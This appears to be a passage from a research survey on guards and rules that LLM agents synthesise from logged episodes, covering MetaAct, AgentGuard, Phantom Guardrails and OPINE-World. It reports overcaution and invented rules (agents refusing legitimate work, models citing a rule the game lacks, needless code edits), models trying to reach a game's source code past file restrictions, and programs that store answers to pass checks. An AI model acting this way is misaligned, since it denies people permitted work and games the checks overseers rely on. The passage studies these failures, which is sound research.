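Much of the evidence comes from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary-school science experiments. Wang, Jansen and colleagues wanted agents to complete each experiment intentionally (*ScienceWorld*, 2022), so most tasks require the agent to use the command "focus on" to declare which object it is working on. In a task quoted in *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the agent must measure the melting point of water. It has to focus first on the thermometer, then on the water, and finally on a red or green box depending on the result. According to the agent's instructions in *MemCompiler* (2026), focusing on a wrong object ends the task at once with a score of −100.

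Agents often focus on the substance before the thermometer, even though the task specifies the order. To prevent this, MetaAct's language model fills in a short form instead of writing code, and picks one of six rule types.

| Rule type | What it does |
|---|---|
| `ordered_once` | Blocks an action until another action has happened once |
| `no_op_repeat` | Blocks an immediate repeat of an action that changed nothing |
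| `idempotence_block` | Blocks an action whose effect has already occurred, including switching back and forth between two actions |
| `revisit_block` | Blocks a return to a place visited since some chosen action |
| `generic_deref` | Works out which object a phrase such as "the substance" refers to |
| `relevance_filter` | Limits a kind of action to objects drawn from the task's goal |

The thermometer rule is an `ordered_once` rule. Its first slot holds "focus on the thermometer" and its second holds "focus on the object under test". Ready-made functions read object names from the goal text, so the same rule can apply to water in one episode and lead in the next. The model also writes a message that the agent sees when the guard blocks an action.

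A fixed compiler then turns the form into a guard. Before any replay, it rejects incompatible combinations of rule type and reading function. The finished guard is deterministic code that runs without a language model.

### Three measures and their thresholds

MetaAct replays each candidate on logged training episodes of the same task type and calculates three numbers.

- **Failure coverage** is the share of failed episodes in which the guard blocks at least one action. It must be at least 0.3.
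- **The effective-action block rate** is the share of effective actions that the guard blocks, where an effective action is one that changed what the agent observed. It must be at most 0.15. The actions come from successful episodes and from failed ones that still earned a minimum score.
- **The success block rate** is the guard's block rate on successful episodes alone. It must be at most 0.10.

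Some guards are meant to block actions that change nothing, so the second measure leaves those actions out. If an agent looks around the same room four times and then succeeds, a guard that would have blocked the last three looks has done no harm.

The thresholds allow a few mistakes, which suits rules like those for the invented delivery agent. Rule C, which refuses bookings at closed depots, blocks all 12 failures and 3 of the 88 successes (3.4%), so it passes. Rule B, which refuses everything, fails both limits on blocking. But rule A, the list of 12 case numbers, also passes with a perfect score, so MetaAct needs some other protection against memorisation.

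### How a rejected rule shapes the next one

When a candidate rule fails, MetaAct sends the language model a report with examples of effective actions that the rule wrongly blocked and wasted steps that it missed. The model then proposes another rule. This is counterexample-guided synthesis with logged episodes in place of an oracle.

A new rule does not have to replace the old one. In each round, MetaAct compares the best specification so far, the new one, and the two combined, and keeps whichever scores highest on

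J = ½ρ + ½ cov − 2 eff − 2 ok.

Here ρ is the share of wasted steps that the guard catches, cov is failure coverage, eff is the effective-action block rate and ok is the success block rate. Each percentage point of wrong blocking therefore lowers the score four times as much as a point of coverage raises it. The search stops when a specification meets all three thresholds and catches 80% of wasted steps, or after three rounds. In the tests, no task got its first acceptable rule in the third round.

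The repair step mattered less than its place in the design suggests. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, the agent's average score on ScienceWorld fell only from 50.77 to 50.66, although rule violations rose from 16.7% to 22.9%.

The same episodes supply the evidence, the corrections and the final check, so a pass says little about new episodes.

### A menu in place of free code

A rule can memorise a case only if it can identify it, for example by a case number or a particular step of a particular episode. None of the six rule types has a slot for such a detail, so the language model can't write a list of exceptions, though it can still choose the wrong type or fill a slot badly.

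Padhi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this to help. They define a language's potential for overfitting as the number of its programs that fit the examples but violate the specification, and prove that this potential grows as the language becomes more expressive. As a compromise, they propose searching several languages of different expressiveness in parallel, so that a less expressive one can supply the answer when it is sufficient.

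Zhao and colleagues checked for one kind of memorisation by rewording the goals of 39 ScienceWorld episodes and replaying the same guards. Paraphrases, synonyms, reordered clauses and irrelevant additions changed none of the guards' decisions on 715 actions. Changing the meaning of the goals produced 22 extra blocks. The result is informative only for rules that use the goal, because rules against repetition don't use it and would pass this test whatever their quality.

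A menu gives less protection against guards that score well by luck. Struggling agents often repeat themselves, so a `no_op_repeat` guard is likely to block an action in a failed episode whatever caused the failure. That block counts towards coverage just as much as one that would have prevented the fatal mistake.

Free-form code can express a much wider range of rules. In AutoHarness, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model writes a Python function that decides whether a move in a text game is legal. The system tests the function by playing, feeds up to five failed steps back to the model, and repeats until every move is legal or time runs out. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that the resulting code made only legal moves in new test runs of all 145 games.

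That score counts only the illegal moves the function lets through, so a chess function that refused every castling move would score no worse. In later matches on 16 one-player games, the language model proposed the moves and the function only checked them. Some illegal moves got through in seven of the games, and they made up 3.4% of moves in one sliding puzzle. A plausible reason is that the model tried kinds of illegal move that the code's own play had never produced. The function still raised the average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, so it can't have refused too many good moves.

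Some rules cannot be written with MetaAct's menu. For example, no rule type compares a thermometer reading with a threshold, so no guard can block the green box when the reading means the red one is correct. An early version of the menu had five types, and seven of ten rejected candidates described a problem that none of them covered, in which the agent wandered away from where it needed to be. Zhao and colleagues added `revisit_block` to address this. The model used it for two or three task types per run, but the number of task types with an accepted rule did not rise, at 8, 9 and 10 out of 16 in three runs with the old menu and 8, 9 and 9 with the new one.

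The larger difficulty was turning a diagnosis into a rule that had any effect. Across 112 candidates, 71% of rejections occurred because the guard blocked no action in the recorded failures. For two task types, all five runs produced only such guards. One of these tasks was to measure the melting point of an unknown substance with a thermometer.

### Rules learned from failures alone

MetaAct gives its language model successes as well as failures because of an early experiment on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that matches a description. When given only failed episodes, the model wrote a rule that wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful ones. Failed episodes alone don't show which of their actions also occur in successful ones. For example, an agent that buys the wrong kettle will have searched, opened product pages and gone back to the results, much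 like one that buys the right kettle.

On ScienceWorld, leaving out the successes did less damage. Neither version showed harmful blocking in replay, and the average score fell from 50.77 to 47.62. The replay check was still in place, and there had been few successes to learn from.

*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) learns from failures but has no replay check on successes. Dai and Wang condensed 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 written instructions, each with a condition, a forbidden action, a safe alternative and, where needed, exceptions. They then ran a coding agent on 100 other tasks, three times with the instructions and three times without. Every task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

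With the instructions, runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, up from none without them. AgentGuard's rules are text that the agent reads, so the agent itself decided to refuse and was not blocked automatically. The reviewers could see which runs had used the instructions. Every test task contained a planted problem, so the experiment can't show how often the agent would refuse ordinary work.

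Over-blocking may also explain a poor result for AgentSpec, a language for writing agent guards (*Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents*, 2025). Each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user for confirmation. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, an agent with AgentSpec rules written by a language model scored zero on WebShop, while an agent with no guard scored 57.6. Nobody had tested those rules on logged behaviour first. But Zhao and colleagues developed a competing system, and a poor set-up could also produce a zero.

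### Does passing the check predict harmless behaviour?

Zhao and colleagues tested the check by replaying accepted and rejected ScienceWorld candidate rules on held-out episodes. The rate of harmful blocking, or blocking correct actions, was 6.5% for accepted rules and 23.1% for rejected ones. The rate of catastrophic blocking, their most severe grade, was 0.2% for accepted rules and 10.0% for rejected ones.

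The effective-action block rate was the best predictor of harm, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.966. This means that a randomly chosen harmful rule would have a higher block rate than a randomly chosen harmless one about 97% of the time, counting ties as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

This is good evidence that false blocks in one set of logs predict false blocks in another from the same simulator. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show that 0.15 is the right threshold. A low rate of harm also doesn't show that a rule prevents failures, since a guard that never blocks anything does no harm either.

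To see which criteria did the work, they kept the candidates fixed and removed criteria from the check.

| Criteria in use | Candidates accepted | Task types with a rule, of 23 | Harmful | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 64.3% | 16 | 18.8% | 0% |
| No coverage criterion | 82.9% | 20 | 15.0% | 0% |
| No effective-action criterion | 70.0% | 19 | 31.6% | 0% |
| No success criterion | 64.3% | 16 | 18.8% | 0% |
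| Coverage criterion only | 81.4% | 20 | 30.0% | 0% |
| None | 100% | 23 | 26.1% | 8.7% |

The harmful rates match whole numbers of task types: 3 of 16 with the full check, 3 of 20 without the coverage criterion, and 6 of 19 without the effective-action criterion. On that reading, dropping the coverage criterion admitted rules for four more task types and none of them was harmful. The rate fell only because the same three harmful cases were now part of a larger group. The effective-action criterion kept out three harmful cases, which is a small number on which to rank the criteria. (The 18.8% in the first row is higher than the 6.5% above, probably because the two analyses count different things.)

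The coverage criterion is meant to remove useless rules rather than harmful ones, which makes the finding about it less surprising. In a separate analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that lowering the coverage threshold to zero added no task types, which seems to contradict the four in the table. The two results would agree if the four extra rules blocked nothing in the recorded failures and the researchers did not count such rules in the second analysis.

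MetaAct also tests whether corrupted logs let bad rules through. With 30% of the success and failure labels wrong, the check accepted 41.1% of candidates instead of 64.3%, and the share of accepted rules that were harmful rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%. The noise mostly made the check stricter, so it rejected more good rules.

### Two failures and hardly any successes

Because the logs contained very few failures per task, the coverage threshold of 0.3 in practice mostly tests whether a guard blocks anything at all in the failures. The median was two recorded failures, both for candidates that blocked something in them and for candidates that blocked nothing. A guard that blocks a single action in one failure has a coverage of 0.5 if there are two failures and 0.33 if there are three. The threshold requires blocks in more than one episode only when there are at least four failures.

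Even a correct rule can fail that test if the logged failure had a different cause. In the example from *AgentGym-RL*, the agent focused on the thermometer first, so the thermometer rule would have blocked nothing. The agent then failed to focus on the water, answered from general knowledge that water melts at 0 °C, and scored zero.

Successes were even rarer, because agents without guards complete few ScienceWorld tasks. One standard agent in the comparison succeeded in 5% of episodes and another in 16.7%. Removing the success criterion from the full check therefore changed nothing in the table. Without the effective-action criterion, the success criterion rejected some candidates (acceptance was 70.0% with it and 81.4% without it), but this did not reduce harm, since the harmful rates in both rows correspond to six task types.

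MetaAct makes up for the shortage by adding failed episodes with a good partial score to the effective-action measure, which gives it more actions to test. However, such an episode may contain the mistake that a rule should block, in which case a correct block counts against the rule.

Another solution is to construct the missing successes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies guards for agents that manage computer infrastructure, where records can change between when an agent reads them and when it acts. It pairs each dangerous change with a harmless one. Suppose an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. In the dangerous version, the snapshot then fails validation, while in the harmless version only an audit field changes. Both changes raise the record's version number. Running the same proposed action against both versions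 under each guard gives every hazard a matching test of whether the guard wrongly blocks a safe action.

In database tests covering 16 operations, a guard that refused to act after any change in the system blocked all harmless cases. One that compared the record's version number blocked 80%, and one that checked the safety conditions themselves blocked none. All three prevented every unsafe write among the hazards they were designed for, so they would have scored the same on a test of failures alone. The guard that checked safety conditions missed all five extra hazards that those conditions did not cover. Building twins requires someone who knows what makes an action safe, which a log of agent failures doesn't show.

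### Several guards at once

Each accepted guard may block up to 15% of effective actions, and an action has to pass every guard in force. If n guards each block a fraction b of effective actions, independently of one another, together they block

1 − (1 − b)^n.

Five guards at the limit of 0.15 would together block 56%, and ten guards that each block only 2% would together block 18%. These totals would be lower if the guards overlapped heavily and higher if no two guards blocked the same action.

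MetaAct allows for this within a task type, because it replays the combined specification before keeping it. The specification for one thermometer task grew to 17 rules this way. But rules that passed separately may never have been replayed together.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by combining accepted rules into sets of up to about 33. Every combination compiled without error. The share of all actions blocked, useful or not, rose from 34.7% with a task's own rules to 44.6% with large sets of compatible rules, and to 51.2% when the rules applied to overlapping situations. In the overlapping sets, 36.7% of episodes had more than half of their actions blocked. The obvious remedy is to repeat the replay on the whole set after adding each rule, which takes little compute because replay needs no language model.

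MetaAct also has a monitor that retires any guard whose observed usefulness is too low after four uses. Only 2 of the 23 ScienceWorld guards reached four uses, so the monitor did not affect the results.

### What the agent did once the guards were live

Replaying a guard on a frozen log is exact only up to the first action it blocks. This doesn't affect failure coverage, which depends only on whether the guard blocks anything in an episode. The two block rates are less reliable because they also count later actions, which the agent might never have taken after an earlier block. Only rerunning the agent shows what it does after a block.

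In the main live comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave one agent the lessons from past failures as text and another the same evidence as guards. On ScienceWorld, an agent with neither broke the focusing rules in 70% of episodes. That rate stayed at 70% with the text and fell to zero with the guards. The guards also raised the average ScienceWorld score from 44.5 to 54.6, while the text barely changed it. On WebShop, the guards cut violations from 40% to 1% and raised the average score by 8.0 points.

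The fall in violations to zero is weaker evidence than the gain in score, because the auditors detected violations with the synthesised guard itself, which can hardly let through an action it is there to block. The zero also depends on how violations are counted. It covers only the focusing rules, and when the auditors included rules against repetition, they reported 78 violations by the guarded agent, all of them repeated looks around a room. In the separate test that removed parts of MetaAct, the full system had a violation rate of 16.7%.

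The score comes from the simulator and does not depend on the guard's own definition of a mistake. Over 60 episodes, the guarded agent scored 10.3 points higher than the agent with written lessons, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 19.8. The advantage was similar with a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, at 13.8 points. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, it was 5.8 points, and the interval included zero.

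Blocking an action often wasn't enough to get the agent to choose a permitted one. When a guard blocked an action, the agent saw the rule's message and had two more attempts. It found a permitted action in 88% of these cases on WebShop but in only 35% on ScienceWorld, even though it could see the exact rule. The messages still helped. With GPT-4.1-mini, showing them without enforcing the rules raised the ScienceWorld score by 5.7 points, and doing both raised it by 8.6.

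In a last experiment, the agent began a run of 100 WebShop episodes with no guards, and MetaAct added them as failures occurred. Each guard was therefore tested only on episodes that came after the evidence for it. Violations occurred in 13% of episodes, compared with 31% for an agent that learned nothing and 35% for one that collected written lessons. The average score rose from 48.4 in the first 20 episodes to 63.8 in the last 20, though easier tasks towards the end could account for part of the rise.

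## The Counterfactual Fabrication Lab: rules for failures that never happened

MetaAct learns from episodes that a simulator has scored as failures. A system that routinely reviews its logs will also find records in which nothing went wrong, and it should add no rule in response to them. In *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ScienceWorld) tested whether language models refrain from adding rules in such cases. Their Counterfactual Fabrication Lab is a small simulation built around a do-nothing control, a test whose designers know in advance that the correct response is to change nothing. For the invented delivery agent, this would mean giving the synthesiser only the 88 good bookings and checking whether it still wrote a guard.

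### A guard against an impossible move

The simulation is a board game on a four-by-four grid. Each recorded game has four moves, such as "B2", each tagged as legal or illegal. A language model reads 12 games and picks any number of guards, including none, from a menu of four. One guard repairs malformed moves and another blocks moves off the board. A third adds notes to the agent's view of the board, which doesn't affect the result. The fourth, listed on the menu as blocking "a special-rule violation", is coded to block illegal castling, a chess move. The game's move generator cannot produce castling, so the violation occurs only if the researchers insert it by hand.

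A deterministic checker reads each game and establishes which violations occurred, so nobody has to judge whether a guard was needed.

The lab rates a set of guards by its suppression score, the share of games that contain no violation after the guards have run. For a set of guards H and a record D,

S(H, D) = (games in D with no violation after applying H) / (games in D).

If 4 of the 12 games contain violations, the score is 8/12 without guards and 12/12 with guards that remove every violation. If no game contains a violation, the score is 12/12 with any set of guards or none, so it can't be used to reject an unnecessary guard. Limits on false blocks, like MetaAct's, would not reject the castling guard either, because that guard never blocks a legal move.

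### What led models to choose it

Five language models each made 12 attempts with each kind of record, for a total of 60 runs per kind. The last row of the table combines three patterns with 60 runs each.

| Record shown to the models | Runs that chose the castling guard |
|---|---|
| Four illegal castling moves inserted | 60 of 60 |
| All moves legal, no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| All moves legal, some squares repeated by chance | 15 of 60 |
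| All moves legal, repeated square planted in 4 of 12 games | 13 of 60 |
| All moves legal, another pattern planted in 4 of 12 games | 0 of 180 |

The first row shows that the models could use the guard properly. They still chose it in all 60 runs with the castling move disguised as an ordinary move tagged illegal and the words "special rule" removed from the menu. On featureless legal games, the models chose no guard in 54 of 60 runs. In the other six, one model chose only the guard that adds notes.

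The needless choices appeared when an agent had happened to play the same square more than once. In one run, the model glm-5.1 wrote that this "violates the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game has no such rule, and every move the model cited was tagged legal.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were applying a rule from other board games, many of which forbid playing on an occupied square. So they planted patterns that resemble no familiar rule, with moves in a shared column, along a diagonal or in the corners. None of these led the models to choose the castling guard. This fits the researchers' explanation, but they tested only one pattern that does resemble a rule. They also argue that the models noticed the other patterns, because the models chose the note-adding guard in 5 to 10 of the 60 runs for each. That is weak evidence, since the models also chose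 it in 6 of 60 runs with no pattern. The models' written reasons are more convincing. In one, glm-5.1 described the diagonal but still did not choose the castling guard.

A familiar-looking pattern was not enough without two features of the prompt. First, in the original instructions, the records were called "failing games" and the model was asked for guards that would remove the failures, although it could return none. Second, the prompt left open whether the game had unstated rules.

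Changing either feature brought the count from 15 to 0 of 60. One version used instructions that referred to "logged games" and asked for whatever guards the episodes warranted. Another included a note that the legal tags were authoritative and that there were no hidden rules. The change of instructions is the more informative test because it mainly removed a false claim that the games had failed, whereas the note nearly gives away the answer. A count of 0 in 60 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

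The effect depended heavily on the model. Of the 15 cases, glm-5.1 produced 11 in its 12 runs, qwen3.7-max produced three and deepseek-v4-pro one. The other two models produced none. With the planted repeated square, glm-5.1 accounted for 12 of the 13 cases. Three more models, added later, produced two cases in 36 runs. The paper's significance test treats the 60 runs as independent, but runs of the same model clearly tended to have similar outcomes. The overall rate of 25% therefore depends largely on which models were tested and is a poor estimate for language models in general.

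### Why an add-only loop keeps a needless guard

Real systems propose rules repeatedly, so Wang and colleagues also ran a four-round loop in which the model could add guards but nothing could remove them. They chose this add-only design to isolate its effect. It is close to some current practice. According to *SkillZip* (2026), self-improving agents' instructions are usually edited like an "append-only notebook".

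Suppose every game in the record is legal and the loop accepts any proposal that does not lower the suppression score.

1. The score starts at 12/12. The model proposes the castling guard.
2. The replay again gives 12/12. The score has not fallen, so the loop accepts the guard.
3. In the next round the guard is already in place, and the loop has no step for removing it. Even if it had one, removal would leave the score at 12/12, so the score would give no reason to do it.
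4. Every later round gives a model that has not yet added the guard another chance to do so.

If each round adds the guard with probability q, the chance that it is in place after k rounds is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows for any q above zero. Wang and colleagues estimated q at 5%, from 11 additions in 221 rounds that began without the guard. But seven of the 11 came in the second round, and two of the five models never added it, so a constant rate is a poor basis for predicting the outcome after many rounds.

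They compared three acceptance rules, using a record with real violations (but no castling) for the second and third.

| Acceptance rule | Record | Castling guard in place after rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if the score does not fall | All legal | 1, 8, 10, 11 |
| Accept only if the score rises | Some real violations | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Accept only with evidence of a real failure | Some real violations | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

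The first result is surprising because the loop's instructions contained no claim that any game had failed and displayed the perfect score in every round. In single proposals, neutral instructions had eliminated the needless guard. Yet deepseek-v4-flash, which had never chosen the guard when asked for a single proposal, added it in 5 of 12 loops. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's role in the loop, which is to keep adding guards. Other parts of the prompt changed too, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause, but it shows that neutral wording is not a reliable defence.

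Requiring the score to rise blocks the castling guard when the model proposes it alone, but the guard can still be accepted as part of a batch. In two runs, the model proposed it with the two guards that were needed, the score rose from 8/12 to 12/12, and the loop accepted all three. Scoring each guard separately would have prevented this, because the castling guard does not raise the score.

The evidence rule requires the model to name, for each guard, a game whose failure that guard would remove. The checker then checks whether the failure occurred and whether the guard removes it. When glm-5.1 cited a game with a repeated square, the loop rejected the guard because nothing had gone wrong in that game. The game deepseek-v4-pro cited did contain a failure, a malformed move, but the castling guard would not have fixed it.

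The zeros in the last row follow from the design, because no game in the record contained a castling violation to cite. The experiment does show that requiring evidence did not keep out useful rules, since the loop accepted both needed guards in all 60 runs.

A loop could also ask the model to delete guards it no longer needs. In a related simulation, models removed a needless guard 88% of the time when asked to look again, and 94% of the time when given an accurate list of what each guard had contributed. But when the list wrongly showed a useful guard as contributing nothing, they deleted it 96% of the time.

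### From a toy game to working agents

The castling guard was harmless only because the model chose it from a menu. The model described a guard against repeated squares, but the option it chose happened to activate code that blocks castling. A system that writes its own code might have produced the guard the model described. In the one record that the paper prints in full, a ban on playing a square twice would have blocked 7 of the 48 moves, all legal. Replaying successes would expose that ban, but not a guard that does nothing. The lab therefore shows how an ineffective rule can pass a replay check, but not how much damage an invented rule could do.

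A do-nothing control is also hard to run outside a toy game, because the designers must be certain that nothing is wrong. Wang and colleagues tried one with defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads). The models built a defence in 59 of 60 runs on supposedly harmless text. However, some of that text contained real attacks, and some harmless outputs looked suspicious because the researchers had assigned them to tools at random. After the researchers corrected both faults, the models still built unneeded defences in 12 of 60 runs when the text contained words such as "password", and in 9 of 60 when it contained bland words instead. The difference between these two results could be due to chance.

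*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested agents on real code, using 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the official fix already applied. The agents still changed the program in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. As in the board game, the wording of the prompt affected the results. GPT-5.4 mini made needless changes in 39.5% of cases when given only the issue, 63.5% when told to edit the code, and 11.5% when told to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if the bug was gone.

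These agents were not necessarily inventing failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was already fixed in about 80% of cases, whether it was told only to reproduce the bug or also told that it could leave the code alone. It made needless changes in 34.5% of cases under the first instruction and 19.5% under the second, so part of the problem was that it did not treat doing nothing as an acceptable answer. On bugs that an earlier patch had failed to fix properly, however, the second instruction raised the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini wrongly did nothing from 77.3% to 93.6%. A do-nothing control therefore needs matching cases that require action, like the inserted castling moves.

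Code review offers a closer parallel to the invented rule. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five older models whether programs met their written requirements. Among 4,190 explanations for rejecting a correct program, 14.1% relied mainly on a requirement that was not in the task. But surplus work seems modest when there is a real bug to fix. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that on average 11% of the code units in agents' patches were unneeded, and that 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than human developers did.

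Deployed agents rarely have a checker that is always right, which weakens the evidence rule. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes rules for itself and language models score its work. During development, these models mistakenly gave 31 scores of zero because the agent had used the system's own read-only tools. A rule that cited one of those zeros would have rested on a failure that never happened. The system therefore records a failure as evidence only when a second kind of measurement confirms it.

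Even a real failure does not justify every rule that fixes it. Of 383 rules that the same system rejected after replay, 211 had improved the case that prompted them but harmed something that used to work. Accepted rules can also do harm by accumulating. In one set of tasks, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and although each had passed its own test, the agent went from scoring 0.017 higher than a version without them to scoring 0.016 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cause might be conflicting rules or too much text. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) likewise finds that instruction files made coding agents slower and more expensive to run, with no significant gain in success.

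Random variation in scores can also let ineffective rules pass the test. The board game's score is exact, so a guard with no effect can never raise it. *DemoEvolve* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of an agent for the card game Balatro that an automated search had selected for its higher score. Its new feature was a warning about one opponent, but the warning appeared in none of the 517 requests sent to the model. The improvement must have come from something else, most likely luck. Checking that the rule ran would have caught this.

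Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, builds that check into a tool for coding agents. Each test task must fail on the broken code and pass on the fixed code, and the tool keeps a new instruction only if it improves results and the agent used it. The tool kept none of 20 deliberately useless instructions, but this was an easy test because the agent never opened them. The tool also kept only two of four instructions known to be good.

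Giampieri's tool will not delete an instruction that has no record of being used, because a rule for a rare situation looks useless until that situation arises. For the same reason, requiring evidence before adding a rule can exclude useful rules. In the board game, castling is impossible, so a guard against it is certainly needless. But a delivery agent that has never worked on a public holiday has no record of holiday failures, so the evidence rule would exclude a sensible guard against holiday closures until at least one delivery had failed.

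## OPINE-World and sketch-based synthesis: detecting programs that store past answers

In MetaAct and the board game, the synthesiser chose from a menu of guards, so it could not store old cases. Unrestricted code can store them, and two systems from 2026 try to detect programs that look up recorded answers instead of stating a general rule. One writes programs that predict what will happen in an unfamiliar game. In the other, a coding agent maintains a program while experts are still working out its rules.

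### A verifier and a record

Both systems adapt counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) credits to Armando Solar-Lezama's 2008 work. If the task is to return the larger of two numbers, for example, the specification requires the result to equal one of the inputs and be no smaller than either.

1. The first example is (3, 1). The synthesiser proposes "return the first number".
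2. The verifier finds (1, 2), for which that program returns 1. The loop adds this input to the examples.
3. The synthesiser proposes "if the first number is 1, return 2; otherwise return the first number". This fits both examples by storing an answer.
4. The verifier finds (0, 5), for which the program returns 0.
5. The synthesiser proposes a program that compares the two numbers, and the verifier proves that no input breaks it.

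If the verifier has no specification and checks only the two examples, the loop stops at step 3. The program with the stored answer passes because (0, 5) is not in the record.

*Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) includes a theoretical analysis of a verifier that returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest example so far. This verifier cannot reject a program that fails only on larger inputs. A record of past cases is weaker still, because it also misses errors on small inputs that never came up.

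*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) measures how well memorisation alone can predict the outcomes of moves in a simulated environment. Its memoriser stores 10,000 random moves and predicts each new one by copying the outcome of the most similar stored move. It reproduced all eight complete runs exactly, but scored only 30% on tests designed to exercise every branch of the rules. A synthesised program scored 100% on those tests, though its synthesiser was given the rules as text and so did not have to infer them.

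### How OPINE-World checks a program

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come with no explanation of the controls or how to win. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that learns each game by writing a program for it. One language model plays and records every move. Another writes a function that predicts the next state of the game from the current state and an action.

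OPINE-World accepts a function T only if T(s, a) = s′ for every recorded move, where s is the state before the move, a the action and s′ the state after it. The replay collects any mismatches. Once a program is in use, the synthesiser rewrites it only when it mispredicts a move. That move then joins the record, so later versions must predict it correctly too.

The system runs the function twice on each recorded move and rejects it if the two answers differ. This is meant to exclude functions with hidden memory, which would disrupt planning. The check should also catch a function that counts its calls and replays the recorded outcomes in order.

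A static check, which reads the code without running it, looks for one kind of stored answer. The synthesiser also writes a goal function that decides whether a state completes the level. When a player clears a level, the next recorded state is the start of the following one. A goal function can therefore match the whole record by checking whether the current state equals a stored starting position. Such a function would not contain the rule for winning, and it would have no stored position to use for a level nobody has cleared yet. Courtis and colleagues found such goal functions when they audited their runs, and the static check now rejects them. The transition function is less restricted, and the synthesiser may organise it as functions, classes or lookup tables.

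The audit also found that the language models tried several times to locate the game's source code, which would have given them the answers directly. The file restrictions blocked every attempt.

A separate critic, also a language model, reviews the program at regular intervals. It looks for parts that are tailored to one level and would fail on a new layout, such as a fixed coordinate where the rule should refer to a wall. The critic can recognise kinds of memorisation that no static check covers, but it relies on judgement, and acceptance still depends on the replay.

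*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives similar advice before the program is written. Its instructions forbid rules that refer to a particular episode or step and ask for the shortest rule that fits the data. *Mind-Studio* (2026) chooses among candidate programs by replaying them on held-out recorded moves.

An exact check may also allow exceptions. In *Tycho* (2026), a program can output "unknown" for a square of the grid. In one game the verifier accepted the program's predictions for all 394 graded moves, but the program had predicted the complete grid correctly for only 94.92% of them.

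### New moves as a source of counterexamples

OPINE-World can make new moves in the game, unlike a system with only an old log. Each move tests a prediction, so the game partly serves as a verifier. After the agent has cleared one level, a planner searches the program for a route to the goal and carries it out one move at a time. The plan ends at the first wrong prediction, which becomes a counterexample.

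To decide where more testing is needed, the system keeps a table of what each action does to each type of object in each local context. Suppose the player moves on three out of five attempts to go right and stays put on the other two. The mixed result suggests that the table is missing some condition. If the system splits the attempts by whether a wall stood to the right, one row shows three moves out of three and the other shows none out of two. Courtis and colleagues combine two kinds of doubt in a score they call ontology error:

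1 − (1 − U_type)(1 − U_row).

U_type is the uncertainty about an object's type and U_row is the uncertainty about the action's effect, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is high if either uncertainty is high, and the agent directs its experiments towards objects with high scores.

In one game, a pressure plate moved a gate. The early levels fitted two rules. Either the gate stayed open permanently after one press, or it switched position at every press. The program used the first rule. On the fifth level, the agent pressed the plate twice and the gate switched back. Replaying the earlier levels could not have shown which rule was right, because they contained no second press that would distinguish the two.

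Continuing to play doesn't guarantee such a discovery. In another game, with the guidance from ontology error switched off, the agent lined up a set of pieces exactly, got no reward, and noted that the idea was wrong, but about 40 moves later it had lined them up again. Even with guidance, OPINE-World learns nothing directly about states it never visits.

### Results and missing comparisons

OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and 160 of their 183 levels. It scored 78.4, on a scale where 100 requires clearing every level about as efficiently as a person. An earlier agent, baseline1, completed 14 games and scored 63.8. The two agents used different language models, and each played each game once. Baseline1 also checks its programs by replay, so the gap in scores doesn't show that replay helps.

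A test on unseen moves is more informative about memorisation. Courtis and colleagues gave several versions of the synthesiser the same recorded play and tested the programs they wrote on 100,000 other moves. The full system's programs predicted 83.9% of them exactly, averaged over five runs. Four altered versions averaged between 64.4% and 73.2%. One had no Bayesian layer (the part that includes the effects table), one had no lasting notes in ordinary language, and two had to organise their code in a prescribed way. The standard deviation between runs was 9 points for the full system and up to 24 for the others, so the ranking is uncertain.

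All of these versions had both the static check and the critic, so the experiment can't show how many stored answers those two safeguards keep out, or whether the programs would predict worse without them.

*Twin* (2026) reports that its programs reproduced 99.4% of 11,314 recorded moves. When they predicted the results of actions the agent had not tried, starting from states it had visited, their accuracy ranged from 9.9% to 98.8% across the same games. Predictions might be even less accurate for states further from the agent's experience.

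*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (Rodionov, 2026), by the developer of baseline1, comes closest to testing replay itself. It compares four versions of a simpler agent. The first kept notes in ordinary language. The second also had to maintain a program of the game, the third was regularly asked to replace special cases with shared rules, and the fourth also had to reproduce the record exactly.

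| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
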